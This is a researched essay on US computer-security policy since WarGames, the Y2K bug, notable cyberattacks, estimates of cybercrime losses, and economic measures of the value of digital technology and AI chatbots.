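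The directive is mostly about foreign spies, though it also mentions terrorists and criminals. Its closest link with the film is an instruction to begin with computers connected to telecommunications networks. The government was worried about other countries secretly reading its files, so Vessey's "much worse" probably didn't mean that a schoolboy could launch missiles.

The White House's undated draft *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* would have given the NSA more power than the signed version did. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have issued computer security standards only if the NSA director approved them. The signed version gave that decision to a group of senior officials from several departments. It also required the NSA to tell the head of an agency before monitoring that agency's communications. So some people in the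 administration seem to have had doubts about the NSA's role well before Congress acted on its own.

### Why Congress curbed the NSA

The directive had a fairly good reception at first. GAO's June 1985 testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), called it a positive step. The second kind of information caused trouble because almost any government file can look sensitive to someone. In October 1986, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) extended the category beyond national security to other government interests, including economic and financial ones. Librarians and database companies feared that intelligence agencies would start deciding who could read information that was not secret.

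Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987. It put the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called NIST, in charge of setting security standards for unclassified federal computers, and left the NSA to give technical advice. One objection to the earlier arrangement was that the NSA works in secret, so the public could hardly check its decisions. Another was that the NSA had a conflict of interest, because an agency that reads other people's messages can gain from weak protection.

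Congress did not reject the warning. GAO told the House in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose. The main dispute was about who should be in charge. In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive that confined the NSA's authority to national security systems. The National Security Council (1992) later released part of the directive.

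### What people knew before the film

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had described the basic weakness in 1967. Once many people share a computer over telephone lines, guarding the computer room no longer protects the information inside the machine. Ware later advised the screenwriters of *WarGames* and told them their plot was plausible. In MEL Magazine, one of the people behind the film recalls that they didn't know computers were connected by telephone until an acquaintance told them. This gave them a way to get their hero into a military system. Much of this research took place in 1979.

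Ware's warning therefore reached the president through a film, sixteen years after he first gave it. The screenwriters deserve credit for getting the president to listen, but not for discovering the danger.

The public also had a real case to consider in 1983, when the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young hackers named after Milwaukee's telephone area code. They had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, the Memorial Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York and elsewhere. One of them, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, was the first witness at House hearings that September, where representatives also watched a clip from *WarGames*. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), by the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, describes his testimony.

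Patrick got in with standard passwords, a much duller method than the film's. Manufacturers shipped computers with these passwords, printed them in the manuals, and relied on customers to change them, which Los Alamos had not done. Patrick said that common sense would have stopped most of the break-ins without any million-dollar security measures. He told a congressman that he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing "once the FBI knocked at my door."

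The closest match in *WarGames* is a minor scene in which the boy uses a stolen password to get into his school's computer. Ware told the subcommittee that a computer should disconnect anyone who enters a wrong password three or five times. Many systems at the time allowed unlimited guesses, so a small computer could try a long list of words as passwords.

The hackers created an account at Los Alamos and named it "Joshua", after the password in *WarGames*. The name is only slight evidence, but it suggests that a warning can also give ideas to the people it warns about. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime at the research institute SRI, complained at the hearings that the media treated hackers as "Robin Hoods of the Information Age".

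The subcommittee concluded that, despite the attention to hackers, the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the computers. Parker had collected about 1,100 cases of computer crime, and Ware testified that insiders had committed the great bulk of them. On this evidence, *WarGames* showed a real weakness but misidentified who usually exploited it. A government that based its priorities on the film would have spent money on keeping strangers out that was better spent on checking its own staff.

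### The criminal law

Congress had considered computer crime before *WarGames* came out. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on one such bill in September 1982, nine months before the film opened. The first federal computer crime law, passed in October 1984, made it a felony to get classified information from a computer without authorization, and a lesser offence to look at bank and credit records that way or to trespass in a government computer.

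In the House committee's report on the 1984 bill, a representative of Telenet, which ran a data network, described the film as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could automatically dial and gain access to other machines. The encyclopedia entry *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* quotes a House report from the same year, which called computer crime a substantial problem with "immense" potential, although nobody could measure it. The film helped members of Congress picture a danger for which they had few statistics. That may have won votes or saved time, but it did not start the legislation.

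Congress expanded the law two years later with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) uses the 414s as its main example of hacking. They had gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 cancer patients and could have changed the doses. The new act made it a crime to tamper with computerised medical records in a way that threatened someone's care. This provision looks much more like a response to the Sloan-Kettering break-in than to *WarGames*.

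The committee also had a survey by the American Bar Association. The association had approached about 1,000 organisations, and more than half of the 283 that replied had been victims of computer crime. Victims may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could have been as low as 14%.

The senators worried about making the law too broad. They changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in two of the offences, to protect people who stumbled into the wrong file. They also exempted government employees from prosecution for looking at data in their own department without permission, and left their managers to deal with it. But they made no such exception in the part of the law that protected financial records. Congress later extended that part to information on almost any computer connected to the internet.

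The resulting law could cover quite ordinary behaviour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complains in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) that the act bans access "without authorization" but doesn't define the phrase. Some prosecutors and employers read it to include breaking a website's terms of use or a company's computer policy. CNET's *From ‘WarGames’ To Aaron Swartz* (2013) links the film to the best-known case, that of Swartz, a programmer and activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. He killed himself in January 2013 while awaiting trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

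The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The court held that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Someone who is allowed to open a file does not break this law by opening it for a bad reason, though they might be breaking other rules. The court did not decide whether a written policy can put a file off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier such as a password.

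Blaming *WarGames* for all this would be unfair, because the early law was fairly narrow and most of the breadth came from later amendments and ambitious prosecutions. A frightening story may make a law easier to pass, but it has much less influence on how people use that law thirty years later.

### The year 2000 bug

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers often stored only the last two digits of a year. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would give someone born in 1965 an age of 34 in 1999 (99 − 65) and −65 in 2000 (00 − 65). It might then crash, fail to pay a pension, or produce a wrong figure that nobody noticed.

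Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but meant changing the stored data as well as the program. A quicker method, called windowing, was to have the program read 00 to 29, say, as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. This only postponed the problem. Either change was simple on its own, but a large bank had millions of lines of old code, and most of the work was finding the dates and testing the repairs.

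People feared that power stations would shut down, banks would lose track of accounts and aircraft would be grounded. They also worried about chips built into lifts, pumps and medical equipment, which were hard to inspect. People also remembered the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980. Russian officers spent New Year beside American ones at a centre in Colorado, so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for an attack.

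The research firm Gartner estimated that the world would spend between $300 billion and $600 billion on repairs. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. These are rough figures, and some of the money bought new computers that their owners would soon have needed anyway.

On 1 January 2000 the lights stayed on and the banks kept their records, but some computer systems failed. For several hours the Pentagon could not use a system that processed pictures from spy satellites, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer more than $91,000 for a film recorded as a hundred years overdue. A more serious error came to light in Sheffield that May. A hospital computer had been miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them had received wrong assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome. These were the kind of date errors people had feared,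 but they did far less harm than predicted.

### Whether the repairs were necessary

Many of the engineers involved are still annoyed when people call the bug a hoax. They had set clocks forward in tests and watched programs fail, so they knew some of the faults were real. The Sheffield case also shows what could happen when a fault was missed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from places that did little. The Australian economist John Quiggin has pointed out that Italy, South Korea and Russia started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, but did not suffer noticeably more. Many small businesses and schools in the high-spending countries also did almost nothing and were mostly fine. If the repairs had prevented a catastrophe, we would expect at least a small one where nobody made repairs.

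The comparison weakens the engineers' case but doesn't disprove it. An Italian company could install the same corrected version of Windows or a database program as an American one, so countries that spent little benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Small firms mostly used fairly new, standard software, while the worst faults were in old programs that banks and governments had written for themselves. Countries that started late could also copy methods and concentrate on the systems that mattered. However, South Korea and Italy had plenty of computers, and free repairs from abroad do not explain why so few of their own programs failed badly.

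Another possibility is that many faults were real but cheap to fix afterwards. As an invented example, suppose an organisation has 1,000 programs, 50 of them have a serious fault, and checking each program costs $10,000. Checking them all costs $10 million. If each failure costs $50,000, waiting costs only $2.5 million and is the better choice. If each failure costs $1 million, waiting costs $50 million and the organisation should check first. The break-even point is $200,000 per failure. Repair in advance could therefore be worth the money for a bank's central ledger but not for an office photocopier.

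This calculation assumes that somebody is free to fix each failure as it happens. The year 2000 was unusual because every unrepaired program would reach the same date within a day, and only a limited number of programmers understood the old code. Waiting would have been riskier if every country had done it, but most did not.

Repairing the large old systems probably prevented considerable disruption, but how much is still a guess, because nobody ran the big banks on unrepaired software for comparison. Much of the other checking was probably unnecessary, and the predictions of general collapse were likely wrong from the start.

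### Counting the fears that did not come true

The possibility of a self-defeating warning makes a quiet outcome hard to interpret.

Suppose that before the date there was a 50% chance that the danger was real, and that people had a 90% chance of preventing disaster if it was. If nothing happens, either the danger was real and people prevented the disaster, which had a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9), or there was never any danger, which had a 50% chance. The probability that the danger was real is now 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%, so we have learned almost nothing from the quiet outcome. If people had only a 10% chance of preventing disaster, the same outcome would reduce the probability to about 9%. The absence of a disaster is good evidence against the danger only when people did little to prevent it or when their efforts could not have worked.

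Not every failed prediction was a warning that worked. Anyone who claims that a warning worked should be able to show that the fault existed and what people changed because of the warning. The year 2000 bug meets this standard for many large systems, but not for the predicted collapse of society.

The warning in *WarGames* mostly did not change the outcome. The government did act, but the computers that produced the false missile warnings had no authority to launch anything, so NSDD-145 isn't the reason no hacker started a war. The more modest fear, that outsiders could get into important computers by telephone, had already come true before Reagan signed the directive.

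Warnings like the one about the year 2000 make a simple tally of past fears misleading. If one of ten fears came true, six came to nothing without much effort, and people worked hard to prevent the other three, anywhere from 10% to 40% of the fears could have been justified.

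## What insecure computers have cost

Outsiders have broken into important computers many times since *WarGames*. The five attacks below show how much harm this can do and help explain why nobody can estimate with much confidence what insecure computers cost in a year.

### Five attacks, from 1988 to 2024

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It got in through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to spread quietly, so each copy first checked whether the machine already had one. An administrator could have blocked the worm by setting a machine to always answer yes, so Morris made it install itself one time in seven regardless of the answer. This was often enough that copies overloaded perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet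 and made them unusable. The US General Accounting Office put the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an appeals court held that the crime required intent to access the computers without authorization, but not intent to cause damage.

Security researchers found Stuxnet in June 2010. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) lists it as the first malicious program engineered to disrupt industrial control systems. It reached the uranium plant at Natanz in Iran and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts think Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, but there is no reliable figure for the financial cost. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made Stuxnet,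 though neither has admitted it. It also spread to around 100,000 other computers, but did little to most of them because they didn't control the equipment it targeted.

WannaCry, released in May 2017, was ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It was also a worm, so it spread without anyone opening an infected email. It used a flaw in Windows that the NSA had discovered and kept to itself until somebody stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Critics of Reagan's directive had worried about this conflict of interest thirty years earlier. Microsoft had released a repair in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the National Health Service in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom, but the Council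 of Economic Advisers, which attributes the attack to North Korea, reports that it cost the world economy billions of dollars.

NotPetya followed in June 2017, spreading through infected updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their files even if they paid. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which was presumably aiming at Ukraine, but the worm could spread from a foreign company's Ukrainian office through its internal network to other countries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and lost up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, which makes NotPetya the most expensive of the five. Economists who study cybercrime aren't sure that it belongs in their totals. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 paper, treats the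 losses as a side-effect of a worm that a state released.

The best evidence of harm to patients comes from a smaller attack. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that does blood tests for several large London hospitals. The hospitals could no longer match blood to patients quickly, so they ran short of type O, the safest type to give without a match. They postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. Synnovis put its own costs at £32.7 million.

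All five attacks were misuse, because people started each one, and governments probably started three. The Morris worm and Stuxnet clearly spread further than their makers wanted. NotPetya probably did too, since it also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. A worm out of its maker's control resembles the runaway machines in films more than an ordinary break-in does, but these worms followed fixed instructions and had no aims of their own. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were different from these attacks.

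### Adding up what victims report

The simplest way to estimate a yearly total is to add up complaints. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). Losses were 26% higher than in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. They came to about 0.07% of American GDP.

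Much of this money has little to do with insecure computers. The largest item on IC3's list is investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, in which victims usually send the money themselves because they believe a lie. Personal data breaches ($1.3 billion), other data breaches ($435 million) and ransomware together make up less than a tenth of the total. Another $3 billion comes from business email compromise, which is only partly a problem of insecure computers. Someone breaks into or imitates a company's email account and tricks staff into paying the wrong person.

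The FBI's figure for ransomware losses is much too low. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, reports it as $32.3 million from more than 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each. Synnovis alone lost more than the total, and the FBI warns that victims often leave out downtime, lost business and repairs.

The Council of Economic Advisers cites an FBI estimate that people report only 15% of these crimes. If that still held in 2025, and unreported losses were as large on average as reported ones, the true total would be about $139 billion, or 0.45% of GDP. That is probably too high, since people who have lost their savings are more likely to report it than people who have lost $50. Still, the assumed reporting rate can change the total more than anything in the complaints.

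### Estimating losses from share prices

The Council of Economic Advisers tried to measure the cost of attacks from share prices rather than rely on what victims say. If investors think an attack will cost a company money, its share price should fall when the news comes out. The Council's economists studied 290 attacks and data breaches reported at 186 companies between 2000 and January 2017. For each one, they subtracted the whole market's movement from that of the company's shares and added up the differences from the day of the news to seven days later.

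The companies lost about 0.8% of their value on average, or $498 million per event, but the median loss was $15 million. For 100 such events, multiplying by the average gives $49.8 billion and multiplying by the median gives $1.5 billion. The average is the right figure to use for a total only if the sample is typical, and this one wasn't, because it consisted of attacks that made the financial news, mostly at very large companies.

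The Council combined its results with a survey company's estimate of how likely a serious breach is. It concluded that malicious activity cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, or 0.31% to 0.58% of GDP. This is probably the most careful national estimate from a government, although it still relies partly on surveys.

Share prices also measure only the harm to shareholders. Thefts of trade secrets reduced a company's value by 6.32%, though the sample had only five of them, while breaches of personal data reduced it by 0.56%. The Council explains that stolen personal data mainly harms customers and employees, and that investors hardly penalize companies for it. The method can't cover small private businesses either. In a 2015 survey that the Council cites, these businesses put the average cost of an attack at just over $7,000.

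### Direct losses, indirect losses and defence

Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* in 2012 at the request of Britain's Ministry of Defence. An earlier report by Detica, part of the defence company BAE, had put the yearly cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion, or about 1.8% of GDP. By its estimate, companies lost £21 billion of that through espionage and stolen business secrets, which experts and the press widely disbelieved.

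Anderson and colleagues divided the cost into three parts:

- Direct losses are what victims lose, such as money from a bank account and the time they spend sorting it out.
- Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, for example when people are too nervous to bank online and the bank has to keep more branches open.
- Defence costs are what everyone spends on prevention, such as antivirus software, fraud detection and police.

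The direct losses from new computer crimes were small. Criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen per year, while indirect and defence costs were at least ten times as much. One network of hijacked PCs sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, but the world probably spent more than a billion dollars to block spam. The researchers concluded that governments should spend less on anticipating cybercrime and more on catching the fairly small number of people behind it.

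Their 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, reached much the same conclusion, even though phones had replaced PCs for many purposes and about half of all property crime had moved online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments. The paper puts the cost of defence in the tens of dollars per citizen. Clayton (2020), one of its authors, gives about $100 in a presentation of the same work.

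Anderson and colleagues refused to publish a total, because some of their figures were measurements and others were little better than guesses. Their British figures, excluding tax and welfare fraud, add up to about $4.5 billion, roughly 0.2% of GDP and a tenth of Detica's estimate. About half of this is business lost because customers and merchants fear fraud, and that loss is one of the hardest items to measure. The sum is useful only as a rough check on other estimates.

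### Figures in the trillions

Some companies publish much larger numbers. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions one firm's estimate of about $1 trillion a year worldwide in 2019 and another's of $6 trillion by 2021. The second, from the market-research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, would be about 6% of what the world produced that year and more than Japan's economy. If losses were that large, we would expect them to show up in company accounts and national statistics.

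CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed estimates like these in *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) and found the highest global figures hard to reconcile with any others. It also pointed out that companies selling security products use national totals to urge people to spend more, often without evidence that the products would reduce the losses. An interested party's estimate isn't necessarily wrong, but its method deserves a closer look.

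The estimates differ partly because they count different things. *Net Losses*, by CSIS and the security software company McAfee, put the global cost of cybercrime at $375 billion to $575 billion. That figure includes stolen intellectual property and lost opportunities, neither of which appears in a typical complaint to the FBI. McAfee's 2018 estimate for North America was 0.69% to 0.87% of GDP, according to CISA.

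The RAND Corporation was more open about the uncertainty. It simulated the cost of cybercrime under many different assumptions, and CISA gives the results for the United States. A quarter of the estimates were below $28 billion, half were below $242 billion, and one in twenty was above $7.7 trillion. The range is so wide that people could cite the study to support very different views of how much cybercrime costs.

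| Source | What the figure covers | Yearly amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX 7 Austin, on the FBI | Reported losses, US, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 0.07% |
| Anderson and colleagues, added up | Losses and defence, UK, around 2010 | $4.5 billion | About 0.2% |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Model based on share prices, US, 2016 | $57–109 billion | 0.31–0.58% |
| CISA, on McAfee | Losses including stolen secrets, US, 2017 | $134–170 billion | 0.69–0.87% |
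| CISA, on RAND | Middle result of a simulation, US, 2018 | $242 billion | About 1.2% |
| Anderson and colleagues, on Detica | Losses including stolen secrets, UK, 2011 | £27 billion | About 1.8% |
| CISA, on Cybersecurity Ventures | Forecast for the world, 2021 | $6 trillion | About 6% |

### How one answer can add a billion dollars

Several of these estimates rely on surveys. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained why this is risky. Survey researchers ask a sample of people what they lost, add up the answers, and multiply the sum by the ratio of the population size to the sample size. This works well for quantities like height, which vary little from person to person, but badly for losses, because most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal.

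SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes an example of a survey in which 5,000 people represent a population of 200 million, so each dollar of reported losses adds $40,000 to the national estimate. If 50 of the 5,000 really lost $200 each, the survey should estimate national losses of $400 million (50 × $200 × 40,000). If one other person, who lost nothing, claims to have lost $25,000, that answer adds $1 billion. The estimate rises to $1.4 billion, 71% of which comes from one false claim.

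In surveys of cybercrime losses, overstatements and understatements don't roughly cancel out as they do in many other surveys, because nobody can report a loss below zero. SecurityWeek's *What do Sex Surveys and Cybercrime Surveys Have in Common?* quotes researchers who warn that a single lie or copying error can change the average by any amount. They found that one or two answers made up most of the total in most of the surveys they examined.

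Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey can badly misestimate losses that fall on a few people. Suppose one person in 50,000 loses $1 million, so that 4,000 people in the country lose $4 billion between them. A survey of 5,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing all of them, and if it reaches even one, its estimate will be at least $40 billion, ten times too much. The estimates would be right on average over many surveys, but a government usually has only one.

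Researchers could ask respondents for receipts, which would help. They could also discard the largest answers, but that may remove the real victims who account for most of the loss. Florêncio and Herley concluded that they had no faith in any of the estimates they examined. That seems fair for surveys of this kind, but it applies less to share prices and to the bank records of card fraud that Anderson and colleagues used.

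### What the money figures leave out

Privacy has no market price. In 2014 and 2015, intruders took background-check files on 21.5 million people from the American government's personnel office, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The government can't replace stolen fingerprints the way a bank can refund stolen money. Many victims will never lose money, but they have still lost control of facts about their health, debts and families.

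Espionage is just as hard to price. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that a Chinese national pleaded guilty to stealing data on American military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter, which had cost the United States $350 billion by 2017. The United States still had the plane, so that figure doesn't measure its loss. China may have saved years of work, and the harm to the United States would become clear only in a war. Companies also keep quiet about being hacked. According to the Council, hackers got into Google and 34 other large American companies in 2010, and only one of those 34 said so publicly.

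These totals include fear only when it changes what people buy. Anderson and colleagues left out victims' distress because it is hard to measure, but they cite British government figures for robbery that suggest how large it could be. The average robber took £109, and the government valued the victim's distress at an estimated £3,048. A stolen password is surely less frightening than a street robbery, so we can't assume the same ratio for cybercrime.

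Deaths are mostly missing too. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. They inferred this from death rates during attacks, without identifying individual victims, and the estimate leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulances had to go elsewhere.

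The largest omission may be attacks that haven't happened yet. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has modelled several, and CISA summarises the results. In the worst, malicious software damages 50 generators and causes long blackouts in the north-eastern United States. The estimated cost ranges from $243 billion to about $1 trillion, depending on the severity and length of the blackouts. The top figure is a hundred times the cost of NotPetya. These scenarios aren't forecasts, because Lloyd's deliberately chose extreme cases and focused more on their size than their likelihood, though an attack did cut off power in part of Ukraine in December 2016.

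The International Monetary Fund reported in April 2024, based on records of cyber incidents, that most direct losses are small, around half a million dollars, but that extreme losses to a single company had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion.

A rare disaster can account for most of the long-run average cost even if it never appears in the yearly data. A $1 trillion attack would add an average of $10 billion a year if it happened once a century, and $100 billion a year if it happened once a decade. The larger figure is nearly as much as the top of the Council's range for 2016. Nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth. CISA warns that past attacks are a poor guide, because attackers change their methods when defences change.

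### A range for yearly losses

A defensible estimate is that insecure computers cost a rich country about 0.2% to 1% of GDP a year, including spending on protecting them. The data are from roughly 2010 to 2017. The low end is the sum of Anderson and colleagues' British figures. The high end starts from the Council of Economic Advisers' upper figure of 0.58%, which seems to leave out most routine spending on protection. Clayton's $100 per person would add nearly 0.2% in the United States, and rounding up to 1% allows for some uncounted espionage. For the American economy in 2016, that would be about $37 billion to $187 billion.

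The true figure for 2025 could be higher. Losses reported to the FBI rose from about $1.3 billion in 2016 to $20.9 billion in 2025, roughly a tenfold increase as a share of GDP. Some of the increase may be due to better reporting, and much of it is investment fraud, which better computer security would only partly prevent. The range also excludes accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage, because the studies behind it counted only deliberate harm. It doesn't allow for a catastrophe either. The blackout in Lloyd's worst scenario would by itself have cost more than 5% of American GDP in 2015.

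## What digital technology has been worth, and whether it outweighs the losses

Losses of 0.2% to 1% of GDP a year have to be judged against what people gained from the same computers. Economists measure those gains in two main ways. They use growth accounting to estimate how much computers add to output per hour of work, and choice experiments to estimate how much people value the services they use, including free ones, such as online maps, that hardly appear in GDP.

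### Computers in the productivity figures

In a book review for the New York Times, the American economist Robert Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He meant that productivity growth had slowed, even in Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American output per hour of work grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973, but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997.

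Growth accounting, which Solow had helped to invent in the 1950s, splits this growth into its sources:

growth in output per hour = *s*ₖ × *k* + *s*ₗ × *q* + *a*

Here *k* is the growth in equipment per hour worked, *q* is the growth in workers' skills, and *s*ₖ and *s*ₗ are the shares of national income that go to the owners of equipment and to workers. The remainder, *a*, covers better methods and anything else the other terms miss. To find what computers contribute, economists treat them as a separate kind of equipment and multiply their share of income by the growth in computing power per hour worked.

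This multiplication explains much of Solow's puzzle. If computers earn 1% of national income and computing power per hour grows by 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is easy to miss. If their share rises to 4%, the same growth in computing power adds 0.8 points. Triplett (1998) reviews this explanation, among others, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*: computers weren't everywhere in an economic sense, because they made up a fairly small part of the country's equipment.

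Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and fell back about ten years later. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated the part that information technology played in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), which covers American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Percentage points from information technology |
|---|---|---|
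| 1974–1995 | 1.56% | 0.77 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06% | 1.50 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56% | 0.64 |

By this estimate, computers accounted for about half of the speed-up and a little more than half of the slowdown. They added an extra 0.73 percentage points a year for nine years, which made output per hour nearly 7% higher in 2004 than it would have been if their contribution had stayed at the earlier rate.

The net gain is less than 7%, because businesses had to buy the equipment. Growth accounting also assumes that computers produce about as much as their owners earn from them, so it can't show whether a company wasted its money. It counts a firewall in the same way as a better stock-control system, because both add to a firm's information technology.

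Some economists suspect that the slowdown after 2004 is partly an illusion, because official statistics miss free services and some improvements in quality. Collis, who works on choice experiments, reports that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points to yearly American growth between 2004 and 2017, and that counting better smartphones would add 0.63. Together these could account for up to half of the gap in the table. But statisticians also missed things before 2004, such as free email, so what they missed can explain a slowdown only if it increased. In 2017, Chad Syverson also objected that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, whether or not they used digital technology heavily, and that the value researchers had found in free services fell far short of the $2.7 trillion in missing American output.

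AI may be repeating the pattern. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found no sign of AI in national productivity figures. In March 2026 he wrote that revised American data were beginning to show one, though he didn't consider the matter settled.

### What people would take to give up a service

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If someone would pay $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70, the surplus is $30, while GDP records the $70. If a service is free, its whole value to users is surplus, and GDP records no payment from them.

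Economists can sometimes estimate consumer surplus from prices. *How much is social media worth?* cites an estimate that the median eBay buyer gained $4 per transaction in 2003, and that buyers gained $7 billion in total. People don't bid to use search engines, so economists have to ask them about hypothetical choices instead.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, put a single question to each person: would you give up this service for a certain time in return for a certain amount of money? They varied the amount from person to person. The amount that half would accept and half refuse is the median willingness to accept, meaning the smallest payment for which a typical person would give the service up. Nearly 65,000 Americans answered questions about losing a whole category of services, such as every search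 engine, for a year. These are the results for 2017:

| Category | Median value per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $13,947–22,080 |
| Email | $8,414 | $6,886–10,218 |
| Maps | $3,648 | $2,687–5,051 |
| Video | $1,173 | $940–1,490 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $700–1,020 |
| Social media | $322 | $240–432 |
| Music | $168 | $129–217 |
| Messaging | $155 | $114–210 |

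Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) calls the figure for search hard to believe. The eight medians add up to $32,252, about what the median American adult earned that year. Willingness to accept can exceed a person's income because the person doesn't have to pay it. The researchers point out that it may also be high because people need search and email for their jobs. But nobody in these surveys stood to lose anything or receive any money, so people could name a very high price without much thought.

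A different test in the same study gives much lower values. The researchers showed people short lists of losses, such as "no access to Facebook for 1 year" or "earning $500 less for 1 year", and asked which was worst and which was least bad. In the resulting ranking, losing all search engines falls between earning $500 and $1,000 less, and losing the entire internet falls between earning $1,000 and $5,000 less. Losing the toilets at home is worse than earning $20,000 less. For search, the values from the two methods differ by a factor of at least 17. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the methods agree closely, with a correlation of 0.91, but this shows only that they put services in a similar order, not that the values are similar in size.

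The researchers also ran an experiment with real money. They told Facebook users that one in 200 would actually be paid, after a check that they had stayed off the site for a month. The median value of a month of Facebook was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, with wide margins of error. So the method gives sensible values when something is at stake, at least for a service people can do without.

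### Larger surveys and newer services

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, extended this work to nearly 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries. They again offered real payments for leaving Facebook. They also compared Facebook with nine other services, such as Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, by asking people to pick the best and worst options from lists. They estimated that the ten services were worth $1.29 trillion a year to American users, including $137 billion for Facebook. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns three of the ten services.

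The weak step is extending Facebook's value to the other nine services. The team multiplied Facebook's dollar value by each service's value relative to Facebook, but best-and-worst lists only reveal differences in value, so the ratios depend on which service counts as zero. Suppose Snapchat scores 0, Facebook 1 and Google Search 3 on an invented scale. Search then looks three times as valuable as Facebook. If Snapchat is really worth 1, the scores become 1, 2 and 4, and Search is only twice as valuable. The $1.29 trillion estimate could therefore be far off even if the Facebook figure is right.

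*GDP-B*, a set of slides by Brynjolfsson (2025), gives very preliminary results suggesting that 24 categories of digital goods were worth $900 a month to the average American, or about 18% of income, beyond what people paid for them. Smokers in the same survey put a high value on cigarettes, which shows a problem with the whole approach. Their answers measure how much they would mind stopping, which is partly due to addiction.

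The newest estimates concern AI chatbots. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for an amount between $1 and $500. Users valued a month's access at $124.50 on average, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the annual total to $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The total has risen since March because there are more users, although the value per user fell slightly.

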